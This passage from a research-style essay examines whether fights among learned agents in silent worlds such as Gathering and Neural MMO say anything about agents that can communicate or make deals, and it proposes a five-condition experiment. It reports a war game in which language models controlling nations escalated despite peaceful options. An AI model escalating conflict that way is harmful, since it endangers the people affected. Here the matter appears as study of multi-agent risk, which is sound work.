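| MAgent, battle | No | No | No | No | No, kills earn more than peace |
| MAgent, gathering | No | No | No | No | Possibly, if attacks earn nothing themselves |
| Gathering (2017) | No | No | No | No | Yes, in the settings that form a dilemma |
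| Melting Pot (2021) | No | No | No | No | Yes, in its mixed-motive games |
| Neural MMO (since 2022) | One token per tick | Yes | No | No | Depends on the scoring |

An agent in these worlds can run away, but it cannot oblige an attacker to stop by surrendering. Scoring can also make peace unattractive where some trade is possible. In a 2022 Neural MMO competition, 21 of the 84 points available to a team were for defeating other players (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2023, *Benchmarking Robustness and Generalization in Multi-Agent Systems*).

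### How much one attack reveals

An invented example shows why an attack is weaker evidence that an agent is a committed fighter when agents can't communicate. Suppose that 30 per cent of agents are committed fighters, which would fight even if they could settle, and the other 70 per cent would usually settle if they could. Without a communication channel, the others can't settle, so they attack 80 per cent of the time, while committed fighters attack 90 per cent of the time. With a channel, the others attack only 20 per cent of the time and committed fighters 80 per cent. The table shows the results for 1,000 agents that each have one encounter.

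| | Silent world | World with a channel |
|---|---|---|
| Committed fighters that attack | 270 of 300 | 240 of 300 |
| Other agents that attack | 560 of 700 | 140 of 700 |
| Committed fighters as a share of all attackers | 33% | 63% |
| Committed fighters as a share of agents that hold back | 18% | 10% |

Before an agent acts, an observer should assume a 30 per cent chance that it is a committed fighter. In the world without communication, seeing it attack raises this only to about 33 per cent, because nearly every agent attacks there. In the world with a communication channel, an attack raises it to about 63 per cent, because most of the agents willing to settle do so instead of attacking.

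Watching more silent fights reveals an agent's type only slowly. Each silent attack multiplies the odds that the agent is a committed fighter by 90/80, or 1.125, while an attack despite a channel multiplies them by 4. An observer would have to see the same agent attack in about twelve silent encounters in a row to learn as much as from one attack despite a channel. That figure assumes the encounters are independent, but a trained network tends to repeat its habits, so the twelfth attack may add almost nothing to the first.

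These results depend on the invented rates. If food were plentiful and the agents willing to settle attacked only 30 per cent of the time in silence, a single attack would raise the probability from 30 to 56 per cent. An attack is therefore better evidence when food is abundant, as in the versions of Gathering where Leibo and colleagues' agents learned to be less aggressive, than when it is scarce. The example also assumes that the channel works. If selfish agents learn to ignore cheap talk, adding it would leave the attack rates at 90 and 80 per cent, and an attack would be no more informative than before.

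The claim that an agent trained without communication would fight "even if it could settle" is also unclear, because a network trained in the first Neural MMO has no input for receiving an offer and no action for accepting one. Researchers would have to train new agents in a world with a communication channel to find out how they negotiate. Fights without communication are therefore evidence about what behavior a reward and a training method tend to produce, not about how a particular agent would bargain.

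Some traits may have opposite effects depending on whether agents can negotiate. Leibo and colleagues found that agents that gave more weight to future rewards were more aggressive, probably because removing a rival brings rewards only later. But in the repeated dispute over food, where B pays A to keep the peace and nobody enforces the deal, A keeps the deal only if it gives enough weight to later rounds. Choosing the least aggressive agents in Gathering might therefore mean choosing impatient ones, which would be the most likely to break such a deal.

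Peaceful behaviour among agents that cannot communicate can also be misleading, because some of the agents may simply be bad at fighting. In Gathering, agents with larger networks attacked more, and Leibo and colleagues argue that this is because aiming at a moving rival is harder to learn than picking apples.

### What silent fights are good for

Even when agents can't communicate, experiments can show which behaviors a reward makes worthwhile. Leibo and colleagues rewarded their agents only for collecting apples, yet the agents learned to hit each other when apples were scarce. This is a useful warning to designers who assume that such agents will leave each other alone. Adding a communication channel would not remove the gain from attacking, only give the agents a chance to find something better.

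Fights without communication also show what each side can expect if bargaining fails. In the earlier dispute over a prize of 100, A refuses less than 45 and B refuses less than 25, because that is what each expects to get from fighting. Anyone who wants to predict or propose a settlement needs these figures. One way to estimate them is to have copies of the agents fight many times in simulation and record who wins and what each side loses.

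The agents could use such simulations themselves. *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton, 2020) describes political scientist Robert Powell's example of two countries disputing a territory they cannot divide. If both trust a war simulator, they can give the territory to whoever wins a simulated war and avoid the damage of a real one. This is the lottery from Fearon's argument, with the simulator setting the odds.

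Software agents could put exact copies of themselves into the simulator, which countries cannot do. If two agents disagreed about which was stronger, they could settle the question by simulating a thousand fights. But each would have to be sure that the other had submitted the program that would really fight, and the loser would have to accept the result.

The best reason to study fights without communication may be that real systems could also lack a channel they trust. Hammond and colleagues (2025) note in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that even AI systems that communicate well may fail to coordinate when they must decide in a split second or when communicating takes too many resources. Dafoe and colleagues give a human example from the Cuban Missile Crisis, when diplomatic messages could take more than 12 hours to process. This delay led the United States and the Soviet Union to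 set up a direct line between Washington and Moscow. Agents whose fight lasts seconds could not use a channel that slow.

Clifton also points out that AI systems lack the signals of intent that evolution gave people, such as credible signs of anger. Clifton is not confident that these systems will bargain peacefully by default. Training that resembles evolution could give them crude bargaining habits, and even rational agents could fight because each insists on a different settlement.

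These are good reasons to study combat without communication as a model of situations in which communication fails, but they don't make it good evidence about what happens when communication works. Most environments without messages also lack other ways to avoid a fight. Two people without a common language can still put down their weapons or hand over some of the food, while the players in Gathering can do neither.

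### What researchers expect from advanced AI systems

Clifton's agenda is about transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Its explanation of why agents fight comes mainly from Fearon and later work on bargaining, and experiments with learned agents are one of its several tools.

Dafoe and colleagues argue that research on learned agents has concentrated too much on games of pure conflict. There are 144 distinct games in which two players each have two choices and rank the four outcomes, and in the vast majority the players have some interest in common. The researchers used keywords to sort citations to multi-agent research, and found that about 10 to 15 per cent of the citations in machine learning and reinforcement learning papers were to studies of purely conflicting interests, compared with 2 per cent in economics.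 Keywords are only a rough guide to what a paper studies, but the result suggests that machine learning gives unusual weight to games in which the players have nothing to negotiate.

Talking probably won't be enough when agents' interests conflict. In the game of Chicken, a driver who hears that the other will drive straight can pretend not to have heard, so two drivers with plenty of time to talk may still crash. A credible commitment works better, because a driver who knows that the other cannot swerve has a strong reason to swerve.

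Commitments can also cause the crash. Clifton warns of commitment races, in which each side hurries to bind itself to a threat before the other does. If both drivers throw out their steering wheels at the same moment, neither can swerve. In a later agenda, the Center on Long-Term Risk looks for changes to bargaining strategies that would leave every party better off whatever strategies they started with, but warns that AI systems might first lock in commitments that rule such changes out. So letting agents bind themselves may reduce fighting only if they bind themselves to agreements that both sides accept.

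Hammond and colleagues distinguish failures that better AI should fix from failures it may not fix. Agents with the same goal mainly need to share information, which should become easier as their abilities improve. Agents with different goals also face the bargaining problem Fearon described. Because that problem comes from incentives, Hammond and colleagues think general progress in AI may not solve it. If they are right, people cannot dismiss fights between agents that couldn't communicate just because those agents were primitive.

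But more capable agents may be able to prove things that people can only assert. If agents can prove how strong they are, the strongest do so, because it makes rivals give way. Rivals then assume that an agent offering no proof is not among the strongest, so the next strongest gain by proving their strength too, and so on down to the weakest. Hammond and colleagues describe related work in which agents reveal private information only if guaranteed that this will not leave them worse off. Others could check such claims by inspecting an agent's code, though Hammond and colleagues say that many results on credible commitment and mutual transparency are still theoretical.

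They define conflict between AI systems as any outcome of a mixed-motive game that the agents could have changed to make someone better off and no one worse off. This includes overfishing, so their example of language models exhausting shared lakes and pastures is not evidence about fights. They also cite a war game by Rivera and colleagues, which is more relevant. In it, language models controlled eight nations, and all five models tested showed some escalation even though peaceful alternatives were available.

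Researchers have also trained agents to give one another incentives to cooperate, but Hammond and colleagues found that these methods had worked only with fairly simple agents and environments. As of early 2025, nobody had really transferred them to language models or real-world settings. Hammond and colleagues add that a method is unlikely to help if it needs every agent to use the same learning algorithm, because competing companies will build their agents independently.

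Leibo and colleagues are similarly cautious about Gathering, saying that their model covers only cooperation that arises "by habit" rather than through conscious deliberation. This limits what the model can show about an agent that weighs an offer before deciding whether to attack. But Clifton notes that advanced AI systems may not behave like the rational agents of bargaining theory either, so the theory cannot simply replace the experiments.

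### An experiment to separate the explanations

Nobody seems to have compared all the main kinds of channel in one combat world and counted the fights. Noble's blind, watching and informed agents come closest among trained fighters, but they could not send messages or make deals. A modified version of Gathering would be enough. Each player would have a hidden strength, such as the number of hits it can take before it leaves the game, and researchers would train new players under each of five conditions:

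- **No channel:** Players can only move, collect apples and fire.
- **Scrambled messages:** Players send symbols, but the program replaces each one with a random symbol before it arrives.
- **Cheap talk:** The same symbols arrive unchanged.
- **Verified information:** A player can choose to reveal its true strength and cannot fake it.
- **Binding deals:** A player can offer a truce and a division of the apples. If the other accepts, the program transfers the apples and fines anyone who fires during the truce.

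The fine should be larger than the gain from an attack. A fine leaves players free to attack, whereas a program that blocked the beam would reduce fighting automatically. Both players must agree to a deal, so neither can use one to bind itself to a threat.

Each condition would run under two rewards, which change only the value of a settlement and leave the world and the possible actions the same. In the mixed-motive version, a player's reward is the number of apples it collects. In the constant-sum version, it is that number minus the number its rival collects. Suppose two players collect 50 apples each in peace and 30 each if they fight. Fighting lowers each player's score from 50 to 30 under the first reward, but both score 0 either way under the second, so a truce raises neither score.

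The main measure would be hits per hundred steps in which both players are in the game. Leibo and colleagues adjusted their measure of aggression in a similar way, because players cannot shoot at a rival that has left. Researchers should also record the apples lost to fighting.

For two players with the mixed-motive reward, three of the views make different predictions. The table compares each channel with scrambled messages.

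| View | Cheap talk | Verified information | Binding deals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talking prevents fights | Fewer fights | Fewer fights | Fewer fights |
| Selfish agents learn to ignore talk | No change | Fewer fights | Fewer fights |
| Only enforceable agreements stop fights | Little change | Little change | Far fewer fights |

People who think a communication channel helps some agents fight others make no special prediction for two players, so the experiment would need a version with three. They expect two players to stop shooting at each other and attack the third, leaving the total number of hits about the same or higher. People who think talking prevents fights expect the total to fall, at least under the mixed-motive reward. The experiment would also have to record who hit whom, because an alliance might not show up in the total. In the constant-sum version, each player's reward would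 be its apples minus the average of the other two's. Two players could then gain by ganging up on the third, though a truce among all three would still not raise their combined reward.

With only two players, the constant-sum reward is a check, because a communication channel should not help them make peace. If adding a channel still made fights rarer, the cause would have to be something other than negotiation. For example, the extra inputs might make it harder for the networks to learn to aim, or proof of a rival's strength might help a weak player decide when to run.

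The scrambled condition could also help explain why the language models in Chupilkin's game became more peaceful before they had read any messages. In a scrambled version, the instructions would describe the channel as usual, but the program would deliver messages from unrelated games. If the models still fought less than in silence, the content of their messages could not be the reason.

To test how well fighting without communication predicts fighting with it, researchers could repeat the same experiment with scarcer apples, larger networks and more patient agents. They would check whether the versions with the most fighting when agents couldn't communicate still had the most when a channel was available. If so, worlds without communication would be useful for comparing risks, even if they exaggerated how often agents fight. But if patient agents were the most aggressive without a channel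 and the most peaceful with one, choosing agents for their restraint in a world without communication could mean rejecting those that would be most peaceful when able to talk.
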